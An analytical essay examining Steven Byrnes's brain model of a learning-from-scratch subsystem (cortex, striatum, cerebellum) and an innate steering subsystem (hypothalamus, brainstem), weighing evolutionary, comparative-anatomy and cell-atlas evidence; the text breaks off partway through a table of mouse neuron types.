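In Byrnes's sense, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The hippocampus is his easiest example, since a memory system is no help until it contains some memories. He thinks the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum are memory systems in this broad sense. He also compares them to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start out random.

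In his account, genes specify the rules by which connections in these parts change, the large-scale wiring between areas, and how fast each area learns at each age, so the parts are not blank slates. Genes do not supply the content that the parts learn. He would still count the cortex as learning from scratch even if 50,000 patches of it each had a different learning rule.

Learning from scratch doesn't have to mean learning from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but has no instructions for singing it. The bird's learning circuits could find the right movements by trial and error. Most people would call the resulting song innate, and Byrnes would agree, even though the circuits that produce it learned it from scratch.

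The most important distinction in Byrnes's model is between learning from scratch and plasticity, the brain's general capacity to change with experience. Parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem change too. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and one in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and can realign them in an animal wearing prism glasses. He compares such changes to updating a counter in a computer program, which stores one number for one purpose, whereas a learning system may adjust millions of values and usually performs better if it is larger.

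Without this distinction, nearly the whole brain would fall on the learning side, because nearly all of it is plastic. Byrnes accepts that in-between cases could exist, but says that every example he has met clearly belongs to one category or the other. He doesn't say how many adjustable values would turn a counter into a learning system. He guesses that eight such values might be enough for the maps in the colliculus, but admits that he doesn't know the details.

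The phrase "at first" is also unclear. Learning can begin in the womb, so a newborn's useful behaviour could already be learned. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader asked whether the brain's starting point is when the neural tube forms, when the first synapses appear, or at birth. Byrnes instead proposed asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the neocortex, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. This avoids choosing a date but makes the claim harder to check, because researchers can record what newborn animals' brains do, whereas nobody has such a program.

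### The parts on each side

Byrnes puts the whole pallium, including the neocortex and hippocampus, on the learning side, along with the cerebellum and what he calls the extended striatum. The extended striatum includes the caudate nucleus, putamen, nucleus accumbens and part of the septum. The amygdala is also on the learning side, because it belongs partly to the pallium and partly to the extended striatum. The steering side consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but also includes the habenula, pineal gland and parts of the pallidum.

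He estimates that the learning side makes up over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, with the cortex and striatum accounting for about 80 per cent and the cerebellum for about 10. These rounded figures add up to about 90, so "over 90" is a rough estimate. It measures the size of the parts, not how much they learn, so it depends on whether he has assigned them to the correct side.

Until July 2024, Byrnes put the figure at 96 per cent, counting the entire telencephalon and the thalamus as parts that learn from scratch. He then removed the pallidum from the count because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem system that controls arousal, and he was undecided about other parts. He also removed the thalamus, which he thinks helps the cortex to learn but does other things too.

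| Structure | MacLean's mature model | Byrnes's model | Embryonic origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | New mammalian | Learning | Telencephalon (pallium) |
| Hippocampus | Old mammalian | Learning | Telencephalon (pallium) |
| Amygdala | Old mammalian | Learning | Telencephalon (part pallium, part subpallium) |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning | Telencephalon (subpallium) |
| Pallidum | Reptilian | Parts steering, the rest undecided | Telencephalon (subpallium) |
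| Cerebellum | None of the three | Learning | Hindbrain |
| Hypothalamus | Old mammalian | Steering | Forebrain, behind the telencephalon in the classical account |
| Brainstem | Mostly outside the three | Steering | Midbrain and hindbrain |

MacLean's reptilian complex consists of the basal ganglia, which Byrnes places mostly on the learning side. Only the pallidum is partly on the steering side. Byrnes remarks that his Steering Subsystem looks like MacLean's reptilian brain, but he is describing the version that includes the brainstem. MacLean's mature model has much less in common with Byrnes's. MacLean did anticipate Byrnes in thinking that the reptilian complex stores learned habits.

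MacLean grouped the hypothalamus with the hippocampus and amygdala. Byrnes puts the hypothalamus in the steering part and the other two in the learning part, because he thinks only the hypothalamus has its main circuits from birth.

Byrnes's division between learning and steering parts doesn't follow the main divisions of the embryonic brain either. It separates the striatum from parts of the pallidum, and the cerebellum from the rest of the hindbrain. A division based on how parts work doesn't have to match embryology, but the mismatch means we can't use embryology to decide whether a structure belongs to the learning or the steering part.

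### How the two sides communicate

Byrnes explains the exchange of signals with the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and is hit in the face by a ball half a second later. After a few such accidents, he flinches at the shout. To learn this, a circuit needs three kinds of connection. The first carries information about what is going on, including the sound of the shout. The second signals when the golfer should have flinched. The third carries the circuit's output, which can trigger a flinch. Inputs that tend to be active shortly before the blow grow stronger until they can trigger the flinch in time.

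Here the learning side makes the prediction, and the steering side supplies the signal that corrects the circuit. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of predictors that work like this, mostly in the extended striatum, and he calls them Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem, such as crying, getting goosebumps or tasting something sweet.

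In the model, these predictors explain how people can cry or blush over things that only the cortex can represent. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, because such concepts form in the cortex during a person's life. According to Byrnes, someone can cry at the thought of kittens shivering in the rain because a predictor has learned that the cortical activity behind this thought usually comes before crying. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive only the prediction "crying is likely", in a form that their inborn circuits can use.

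Decisions work in a similar way. The cortex produces a thought, a term Byrnes uses for anything from a plan to a memory. The Thought Assessors turn it into a set of predictions. The Steering Subsystem combines these with its own information about hunger, pain and so on, and sends back a signal of how good or bad the thought is overall. A good thought grows stronger and can start a movement, while a bad one fades and makes room for another. Over time, the cortex learns to produce thoughts that get a good response. It also learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its predictions against the sights and sounds that arrive.

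The Steering Subsystem can accept a prediction or override it. A rat that dislikes very salty water learns that anything associated with the water is bad. If the rat later runs short of salt, the prediction of a salty taste should make those same things attractive, even though the rat's past experience with them was unpleasant. Byrnes uses this case to argue that the brain must predict several specific outcomes, not just a single amount of reward.

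He thinks the cerebellum has a different function: it contains around 300,000 predictors that learn to send signals a fraction of a second before they would otherwise arrive, which makes up for delays in nerves and in the cortex. He presents all of this as his current view and warns that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on it.

### Why each side needs its own senses

In mammals, signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. Taste also has two processing centres, one in the cortex and one in the medulla. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes thinks a brain that combines learning with inborn reactions needs the duplication.

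His argument starts with a mouse that has to run from a hawk the first time it sees one. The connection between a dark, growing shape overhead and the command to run must therefore exist before the mouse has seen a hawk. Genes can build such a connection only if they can specify the cells at both ends. They can do this in the tectum because the cells that detect looming shapes develop in much the same way in every mouse, and growing fibres can link them to an escape circuit.

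On Byrnes's account, cells in the visual cortex come to represent whatever patterns turn up in the animal's experience. Some cells may come to respond to looming shapes, but they will be different cells in different mice, and a mouse may have none. Genes can't specify a connection from cells whose role depends on later experience. So if the cortex learns from scratch, the detector for an inborn reaction has to be somewhere else.

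The mouse still needs its visual cortex, because an inborn detector can respond only to the kinds of things that mattered to the mouse's ancestors. A golfer can learn to flinch at the swing of a club, and a person who keeps hitting their head in a certain cave can learn to duck there, even though evolution could not have prepared anyone for that cave.

The same reasoning applies to teaching signals. If the brain rewards an infant for looking at faces before the cortex has learned what a face is, some other part must be able to detect faces, at least crudely. Byrnes cites 1991 work by Morton and Johnson as evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces.

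The laboratory-born deer mice that ran from a looming shape fit this argument well, as do larval lampreys, whose tectum can move the eyes before the pallium can. But neither case tests Byrnes's claims about the cortex. Two visual pathways could also have survived for other reasons, such as the speed of the shorter one.

His conclusion follows if the cortex learns from scratch. If genes gave even a few cortical cells a fixed role from the start, they could also wire those cells to an escape circuit. The same commenter asked why evolution wouldn't do something like this. Edges have been part of the visual world for as long as eyes have existed, so an animal would benefit from a cortex already prepared to detect them.

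### Why the cortex might start with nothing

One of Byrnes's reasons for thinking the cortex learns its abilities is that it looks similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. A single learning method could produce all of these abilities if each area received different inputs and teaching signals. He can't see how such similar tissue could do such different things if its abilities were inborn. But similar tissue could contain small inborn differences that learning builds on. Even strong supporters of uniformity allow for variation. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who writes about the brain, claims only that cortical regions have a "huge amount of commonality".

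Byrnes has a more specific argument based on granule cells, which are tiny neurons. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They seem to mix incoming signals in many different combinations, which makes similar situations easier to tell apart. Byrnes thinks the fine detail of this mixing is random, since the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information and could hardly specify every connection. If so, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn what the signals mean before they can use them.

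The best evidence for such randomness comes from fruit flies. Genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that learns about smells. Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates. His commenter accepted the argument for the cerebellum but doubted it for the neocortex, where neighbouring input cells tend to respond to similar things. If a cell's inputs are alike, mixing them at random doesn't erase their meaning. The argument is therefore stronger for the cerebellum than for the neocortex, which is the part of the brain that matters most to the model.

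Byrnes says he relies most on less direct evidence. For years he has tried to explain facts about the brain and behaviour by assuming that these parts learn from scratch, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. He argues that if the assumption were false, he should have got stuck by now. This is a good reason for him to keep working on the idea, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, because a flexible theory can usually explain facts that are already known.

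Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few have asked the question in this form. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has said that the cortex learns from scratch. The closest match Byrnes has found is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along a similar boundary. His likely opponents, he says, include Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised abilities. Their best-known arguments predate his series, so they are objections to the general idea rather than replies to him.

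### Hawkins's old brain and new brain

Hawkins, who influenced Byrnes, divides the brain in much the same place. In *A Thousand Brains*, he calls the learning part the "new brain" and the rest the "old brain". These names still reflect MacLean's idea that evolution added a thinking part to a finished primitive one, which evidence from lampreys contradicts. Byrnes drops the names and holds that the earliest vertebrates had simpler versions of both subsystems.

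The two also disagree about where motives come from. Byrnes suspects Hawkins places urges such as hunger and sex in the old brain, and higher aims, such as discovering the secrets of the universe, in the neocortex. He finds this inconsistent with Hawkins's view that the neocortex builds a model of the world and has no goals. A neocortex without goals would have no reason to want a better future or resist the brainstem.

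In Byrnes's model, all motives trace back to the Steering Subsystem. A person on hunger strike may experience the wish to eat as an intrusion and the wish for freedom as their true self, but Byrnes thinks both wishes come from inborn drives. If someone asks why the striker wants freedom, and then why they want whatever freedom leads to, the answers have to end with something that simply feels good or bad. The two subsystems therefore work together rather than compete for control of the person, and Byrnes compares them to two interlocking gears in one machine.

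The argument rests mainly on how learning systems work. As biological support, Byrnes cites evidence that some small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus drive parental care and others drive aggression. He expects the same to be true of people, but a drive to care for pups is very different from a political ideal. Curiosity is also a difficult case, because what counts as new depends on what the cortex has already learned. Byrnes thinks the cortex sends signals to the brainstem that affect the reward there, and he concedes that assigning this connection to the learning or steering part is a little arbitrary.

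### Adam Marblestone's support

The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone has done much to popularize the model. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he calls it "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Byrnes's proposal fits Marblestone's own argument, made in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specific teaching signals for different parts of the cortex. His list of structures is nearly the same as Byrnes's. He puts the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum on the learning side, and the hypothalamus and brainstem on the steering side, with contributions from regions such as the pallidum.

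Marblestone is most interested in how inborn drives become attached to learned ideas. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. No inborn circuit can represent "scientist", so he thinks a Thought Assessor must have learned to connect the situation with a more basic social reaction. He explains laughter in a similar way. It may have begun as a signal that a fight is only play, and babies laugh when they are safe but notice a hint of danger, as in tickling or peekaboo. As they grow up, their Thought Assessors could learn to recognise the same mix of safety and danger in a joke or an awkward silence.

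Byrnes finds some of his best evidence in songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises thousands of times, and certain dopamine cells respond according to how well each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, this correction stops. So the reward must depend on both a comparison made inside the brain and the social situation. That supports the general idea of an internal teacher, but it doesn't show that the teacher is a Thought Assessor. Byrnes says he doesn't know what calculation controls those dopamine cells.

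Marblestone also cites the large number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the fruit fly's dopamine cells, which come in about 20 kinds and send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolated animals seek company. The fly and mouse studies suggest that brains have many separate teaching signals and that the hypothalamus contributes to social motives, but both findings are compatible with the cortex having plenty of inborn content.

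Others have questioned how new the proposal is. A commenter on Marblestone's Dwarkesh Podcast interview, who had a background in psychiatry, neuroscience and psychoanalysis, wrote that people had worked on many of these ideas before. Byrnes agrees that the division into two subsystems is not original. The Thought Assessors are the more distinctive part of his theory, but they also have the least direct evidence.

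Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". He says that looking for Thought Assessors without better maps of the brain would mean searching without quite knowing where to look, and he expects the mapping to require large projects and more than a few years. He also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. The deer mouse experiments made this kind of comparison for escape behavior, and the difference they found was in a part of the brain that Byrnes assigns to steering.

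## Which evolutionary objections to the triune brain apply to learning versus steering?

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls the triune brain "rubbish" and then admits that his own model resembles it. He says he disagrees with MacLean about whether the brain has two parts or three, and about which regions belong to each. But he thinks the triune brain's problems don't carry over to his model, because he doesn't claim that either subsystem is newer than the other. In his account, the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning part in the forerunner of the cortex, and the forerunners of the hypothalamus and brainstem steered it. Both parts have since become larger and more elaborate.

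Byrnes cites Cisek for the anatomy, which the lamprey evidence supports. Byrnes's claim about what the early pallium did is harder to support, because anatomy can show that a part existed but not how it worked.

### Order, layers and frozen parts

The lamprey brain parts that refute MacLean's order of appearance fit Byrnes's division, since they include both learning and steering parts. Two of his learning parts are less certain in lampreys, which have at most a rim of cerebellum and an amygdala that is hard to identify. Byrnes can accept that some learning parts evolved later, because he only needs the earliest vertebrates to have had at least one.

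It is less clear that the early pallium learned from scratch. It could have started with useful inborn connections and come to depend on learning much later in evolution. In living lampreys, the pallium gains control of the eyes only late in development, long after the tectum does. Byrnes would expect this delay, but an inborn circuit that matures slowly would produce it too. A better test would be to raise lampreys without normal visual experience and see whether their pallium could still guide their eyes.

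Inborn circuits may well have evolved before learning ones, in animals that preceded the vertebrates. A system that learns from reward needs some other part of the animal to register that food is good and injury is bad. The simplest nervous systems in Cisek's reconstruction consist of cells that sense something and then contract or release a hormone, with no separate learning part. Steering would then be older than learning, but it would have appeared hundreds of millions of years before the reptiles that begin MacLean's sequence. Byrnes's model works with either order.

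The objection to added layers doesn't apply to Byrnes either, since he never describes the Learning Subsystem as a finished part that evolution placed on top of another. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a basic blueprint that reptiles, birds and mammals share, in which each territory can change in its own way, and Byrnes's account requires only that.

He also doesn't claim that the old parts stopped evolving, and his model would have trouble explaining differences between species if they had. He thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's learn different things mainly because their steering parts reward different things, such as burying nuts for the squirrel and gaining social status for the person. He compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the code that carries out specific real-world rules, such as which forms to attach to a California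 tax return. Rules like these have to change when an animal's way of life changes, and the escape threshold of deer mice shows that they can.

The objection has more force against the learning part of the model, because surveys of cell types show that evolution has changed much more than its size. The excitatory cells of the pallium differ greatly between birds and mammals, and the neocortex seems to have cell types that evolved in the mammalian lineage. These findings don't refute Byrnes, who calls the cortices of squirrels and humans "vaguely-similar" learning algorithms but allows for genetic differences in learning rules and large-scale wiring. He still has to show that changes in the learning part matter less to what a species does than changes in steering, and his comparison of squirrels and humans only illustrates that claim.

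He objects that MacLean's triune brain groups parts in a way that makes no functional or embryological sense. The groups in his own model don't follow embryology either, so he can defend them only on functional grounds.

### The telencephalon's share of the brain

Byrnes comes closest to a ladder of species when he argues that intelligence depends on a large Learning Subsystem. As evidence, he lists the percentage of the brain that the telencephalon takes up in six kinds of animal. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a ratio.

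| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume | Telencephalon for each unit of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
| Certain parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |

Byrnes takes the human figure from one reference, the chimpanzee figure from another and the remaining four from a third. Other measurements suggest that the numbers are about right. Neurotorium's *Telencephalon anatomy* gives about 85 per cent for humans, though by weight instead of volume. Striedter and Charvet (2008) report about 52 per cent for the bobwhite quail, a relative of the chicken. They also report about 68 per cent for parakeets, which are parrots, so Byrnes's 77 per cent for "certain" parrots does not apply to parrots in general.

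The crocodile figure also needs some care. Researchers often estimate the brain sizes of reptiles and fossil animals from the space inside the skull, which a reptile's brain does not fill. *Volume of the crocodilian brain and endocast during ontogeny* measured how much of its section of this space each part of the brain fills. In an older juvenile, the forebrain filled 71 per cent of its section, while the midbrain and hindbrain each filled 46 per cent. In a large adult, all three filled about a third or less. A cast of the space inside the juvenile's skull would therefore understate the forebrain's share of the brain, and the error would change with age.

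Even accurate figures for the telencephalon would not measure the Learning Subsystem, because Byrnes says only that the two mostly overlap. The telencephalon excludes the cerebellum, which he counts as a learning part and estimates at about a tenth of the human brain, and it includes the pallidum, parts of which he assigns to steering. The mismatch is small in people but can be very large in other animals. In the elephantnose fish, the cerebellum is the largest part of the brain. Ranked by its telencephalon, the fish would be near the bottom of the list, even though most of its brain could be learning tissue by Byrnes's definition.

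Byrnes uses the animals on this list to argue that flexible behaviour correlates with a large telencephalon, wherever an animal sits on the family tree. He doesn't say that they represent stages of human ancestry. The order from frog to crocodile to chicken to chimpanzee to human looks very much like the old ladder, but the parrots don't fit it. They come within two percentage points of the chimpanzee, although they are no more closely related to humans than the crocodile is, and they are among his best evidence for the correlation.

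Six hand-picked animals can't establish a correlation, though, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used. Sayol (2016) notes that primate studies have used as many as 26 measures of brain size, and that disagreement over them is one reason the debate about how brains enlarge remains open. In birds, researchers can compare the telencephalon with the body, the brainstem or the rest of the brain, among other options. Byrnes's choice has some support. *Brain Architecture and Social Complexity in Modern and Ancient Birds* (2004) found that the telencephalon's share of brain volume separates birds by social structure better than measures of brain size adjusted for body size. But it says only that this share "perhaps" reflects cognitive ability.

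Neuron counts are stronger evidence for his view. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* combined new counts from 37 species of birds and 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles with published data, covering 251 species in all. Birds have brains about six times as large as those of reptiles of the same body weight, and mammals about eight times as large. Neurons are also more densely packed in birds and mammals, even though density usually falls as brains get larger. The family tree shows that these increases evolved separately in the two groups.

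Fessl reports in *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains* that the increases in neuron numbers were especially large in the forebrain and cerebellum. Byrnes puts most of the forebrain's bulk and all of the cerebellum on the learning side, so his model would lead us to expect this. Fessl also reports that neuron numbers rose sharply only four times in more than 300 million years, which fits poorly with an evolutionary ladder in which they rise steadily towards humans. However, some of the experts Fessl consulted doubt that neuron numbers are a good guide to cognition, and a count cannot show whether the extra neurons learn from scratch.

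Fishes complicate the pattern further. Some wrasses, a family of reef fishes, break open shellfish by striking them against rocks. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* links their abilities to thick bundles of fibres between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a structure at the base of the brain that mammals and birds lack. The inferior lobe is mostly part of the midbrain. If it contributes to tool use, either the telencephalon isn't the only part of the brain that supports flexible behaviour or some fishes have a learning part missing from Byrnes's list.

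### How a falling share can hide growth

The steering parts can grow even as their percentage of the brain falls, if the telencephalon grows faster. Suppose an ancestor has a brain of 100 units, with 22 in the telencephalon and 78 elsewhere. Over time, the telencephalon grows about 237-fold, to 5,220 units, and everything else grows tenfold, to 780. The telencephalon now makes up 87 per cent of the brain, and the share of everything else has fallen from 78 to 13 per cent even though it is ten times its original size.

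The rest of the brain has fallen from 78 per cent to 13 per cent of the total while growing to ten times its former size. If it hadn't grown at all, the telencephalon would have needed to grow only about 24-fold to reach the same 87 per cent, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the other parts grew.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. By Byrnes's percentages, the human telencephalon is about 3.3 times as large and the rest of the brain is nearly twice as large, although its share falls from 21 per cent in chimpanzees to 13 per cent in humans. These figures are compatible with Byrnes's claim that both subsystems expanded in our lineage. But "the rest" includes the cerebellum, so the calculation doesn't give the size of the Steering Subsystem either. Size is also a poor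 measure of change in a part that contains many small, specialised circuits, because a species could become more cautious without its midbrain getting bigger.

### Do brain parts enlarge together?

Byrnes infers from the figures that recognisably intelligent behaviour requires a massively enlarged Learning Subsystem. The strength of this inference depends partly on whether evolution can enlarge one part of the brain without the others, which researchers have long disputed.

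Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eaters such as shrews and hedgehogs). They found that the size of the whole brain predicts the size of most of its parts quite accurately, with the olfactory system as the main exception. They also found that brain parts form their neurons in much the same order across mammals, and that those that finish late, such as the neocortex, grow most as brains get bigger.

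This happens because the cells that produce neurons multiply by dividing. Suppose these cells divide 5 times in a part of the brain that develops early and 10 times in one that develops late. If evolution stretches the whole schedule by a fifth, the early part gains one round of division and doubles in size, while the late part gains two rounds and quadruples. A single change that lengthens development would raise the late-developing cortex's share of the brain, even without selection for a larger cortex in particular.

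Barton and Harvey (2000) argued the opposite in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*. They found that the neocortex is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Parts with strong connections to each other had also changed size together, independently of other parts. This suggests that selection can enlarge a working circuit without enlarging the rest of the brain.

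The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mammal brains vary in size more than a thousandfold, so overall size will explain most of the variation in any one part. A fivefold difference between two groups can look minor on that scale, even though it is large for an animal. Both processes probably operate, and researchers mainly disagree about how much each contributes.

Parrots are a good example of brain parts enlarging separately. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* finds that the telencephalon and SpM, a midbrain relay from the telencephalon to the cerebellum, are unusually large in parrots compared with other birds, but the cerebellum is not. Across birds as a whole, however, the sizes of the telencephalon and cerebellum are correlated even after allowing for the rest of the brain.

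So the parts that Byrnes groups as the Learning Subsystem don't always expand as a unit, and a piece of the midbrain can expand along with one of them. This is only a small problem for his grouping, because parts that learn in a similar way can still be useful for different things, but it does make his percentages weaker evidence. If Finlay and Darlington are mostly right, the human figure of 87 per cent is largely what we would expect in a primate with such a big brain. Selection could have favoured a bigger brain for many reasons, and the high share would follow whether or not the extra cortex was the part that mattered. If Barton and Harvey are mostly right, the high shares of primates and parrots are better evidence that selection favoured the telencephalon itself.

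### Cortex and the insect mushroom body

Byrnes extends his history beyond vertebrates by suggesting that the cortex is homologous to the insect mushroom body. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body and to the lateral horn, which handles inborn responses. He compares this with the two visual pathways of mammals. If both arrangements come from a common ancestor, learning and steering parts have existed side by side for around 700 million years.

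The best evidence that mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium are homologous comes from the marine worm *Platynereis*. In *Profiling by image registration reveals common origin of annelid mushroom bodies and vertebrate pallium*, Tomer and colleagues (2010) mapped gene activity in the brains of its larvae. They could stain each larva for only a few genes, but the larvae develop so uniformly that the team could align the images on one reference brain and map many genes cell by cell. The worm's mushroom bodies grew from a region that had a similar combination of active genes to the vertebrate pallium and a matching position relative to its neighbours. The team concluded that the common ancestor of worms and vertebrates already had a forerunner of both structures.

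This is fairly strong evidence, but the worm is not an insect, so Byrnes's claim requires both that the mushroom bodies of insects match those of worms and that those of worms match the vertebrate pallium. Another problem is that amphioxus, sea squirts and acorn worms, which are all closer to vertebrates than annelids are, have no obvious large centre for learning about smells. Either these lines lost it, or the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates had only a small patch of sensory tissue, which became larger separately in each group. The region in adult amphioxus that resembles the telencephalon would fit the second possibility.

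In that case the structures could be homologous as regions but have evolved into learning systems independently, much as the wings of birds and bats are homologous only as forelimbs. Similar wiring is weak evidence that the cortex and mushroom body inherited theirs from a common ancestor, because this kind of circuit has probably evolved more than once. Byrnes uses the mushroom body's random mixing of inputs to explain the granule cells of the cerebellum, which is part of the hindbrain. If the mushroom body shares its ancestry with the pallium, its resemblance to the cerebellum must be convergent.

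Byrnes is fairly cautious about the homology, noting that scientists know little about the common ancestor and that he knows even less. He looked for further evidence in the nematode *C. elegans* and found a 2010 study by Ha and colleagues that describes two smell pathways, one for learning and one for inborn responses. He thinks this fits his picture better than the popular idea of evolution as pretraining, in which a single pathway starts with useful inborn settings that experience then adjusts. But he doesn't know to what extent the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch.

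Byrnes argues that mammals need a separate inborn pathway because genes can't specify in advance which cortical cells will come to represent a hawk. That problem hardly arises in *C. elegans*. An adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, and practically every worm has the same ones, so genes can specify each neuron individually. This is a reason to doubt that the worm has two pathways. If it has them anyway, there must be some other reason, which might also apply to larger animals.

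Byrnes's model of the human brain doesn't depend on whether the cortex and mushroom body are homologous. If they are, the learning side is very old. If they are convergent, two lineages independently evolved a learning pathway beside an inborn one, which would suggest that the combination is useful. Convergence would arguably be better for Byrnes, since it would give him two independent cases instead of one. But neither result would show that a mammal's cortex learns from scratch, and the dispute can't test the model if both results count in its favor.

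### Cisek's objection to starting with functions

Byrnes relies on Cisek's account of evolutionary history, but Cisek's method could count against the way Byrnes builds his model. Cisek distrusts theories that start with a function and then look for the brain system that performs it, because evolution doesn't design parts for tasks as an engineer would. He quotes the philosopher Horst Hendriks-Jansen, who wrote that "functional decomposition and natural selection do not mix".

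Byrnes divides the brain by function, and some of his reasoning is the kind Cisek warns about. He defends the brain's duplicate sensory systems partly by saying that he would put two of them in an artificial general intelligence. A good engineer's choice of a design is poor evidence that evolution produced it. His main argument for the duplication, however, is that genes cannot attach an inborn reaction to cells whose meaning depends on later experience. This is a limit on what development can do, and Cisek builds his own theory from limits of that kind.

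A distinction based on how parts work also doesn't have to follow ancestry. In the immune system, for example, genes specify some receptors in advance, and these recognise common features of microbes. Cells make other receptors by shuffling pieces of genes partly at random, and the body then multiplies the cells whose receptors match an invader. Lampreys and mammals both have the shuffled kind, but they build them from different molecules that evolved separately. Immunologists still find it useful to distinguish inborn from acquired immunity in both animals. The distinction between learning and steering could likewise hold even if different lineages evolved their learning parts independently.

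Immunologists can sequence the receptor genes and see the shuffling. Byrnes has no evidence as direct for the cortex, and until someone finds it, the division into learning and steering parts remains a hypothesis about how those parts work.

Cisek disagrees with Francis Crick, who thought it reasonable to find out how a mechanism works before worrying about how it evolved. Byrnes's approach is closer to Crick's, but he should still be able to answer a question that Cisek's method raises, which is how his two subsystems separated. Any two subsystems must once have been a single system, and the animal had to survive each step of the separation. Byrnes says that both of his subsystems are ancient, but he doesn't describe how they separated.

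A system that learns from scratch produces nonsense at first, and Byrnes suggests that these early outputs might make an animal twitch. A large system of this kind with direct control of the muscles would be dangerous to a young fish, so the first ones to evolve were presumably small or had little power over movement.

Cisek's reconstruction offers one way the learning part could have evolved. In his account, the early telencephalon released approach and escape circuits that already worked in the tectum, rather than producing movements itself. An animal that sometimes picks the wrong working action is better off than one that thrashes about, and it could learn from the result. Cisek also derives the telencephalon from a segment of the hypothalamus, so on his disputed map the largest learning part would have separated from tissue that Byrnes assigns to steering. Neither Cisek nor Byrnes proposes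 this combined history, but it is compatible with both accounts.

Cisek's objection applies more strongly to the labels Byrnes uses within the Steering Subsystem. Because Byrnes is interested in AI, he sorts its contents by whether an AGI would need them. He says general intelligence probably requires a curiosity drive but not social instincts. These categories may help an engineer decide what to build, but they give little guidance about which circuits exist in an animal. Byrnes partly concedes this when he says nobody should expect each English word for a drive to match one inborn circuit.

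What looks like curiosity to an observer could easily be several behaviors that evolved at different times. In Cisek's scheme, exploring when hungry is much older than learning the layout of a place when well fed. The second behavior depends on the medial pallium, which Byrnes puts on the learning side. A researcher looking for a single curiosity circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem might therefore fail to find one, even if Byrnes is right that the steering parts supply the reward.

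## Do brain cell types divide into a learning kind and a steering kind?

The cortex and cerebellum contain most of a mouse's neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem contain more types of neuron. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko of the Broad Institute explain this difference using Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems. They argue that evolution enlarges the learning parts by repeating a few cell types and the steering parts by adding new ones. If they are right, Byrnes's division is reflected in the brain's cell types. The broad pattern in the cell-type counts is fairly reliable, but it supports the division less than it seems to.

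### How an atlas sorts brain cells

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each kind of cell uses a different selection of them. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, so researchers can sequence this RNA to find out which genes are active. They usually trap single cells, or just their nuclei, in tiny droplets and label all the RNA in a droplet with the same barcode. Software then groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and researchers treat each cluster as a possible cell type.

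Several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain in December 2023. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept the 4 million with good enough data. They sorted these into 34 classes, which they divided into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sorted 4.4 million nuclei from 55 mice into 4,998 clusters. In both atlases, about 97 or 98 per cent of the clusters consist of neurons.

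Sequencing does not record exactly where in the brain a cell was, so both teams also measured gene activity in thin slices of brain. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, did this for about 10 million cells and more than 1,100 genes. They labelled each cell with its best-matching cluster in the atlas by Yao and colleagues, so their map is good evidence of where the clusters are, but not a third independent count of them.

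### Where the variety lies

All three teams found the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The table gives the numbers from Yao and colleagues, who grouped related neurons into six slightly overlapping sets.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the pallium | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the pallium and subpallium | 52 | 1,051 |
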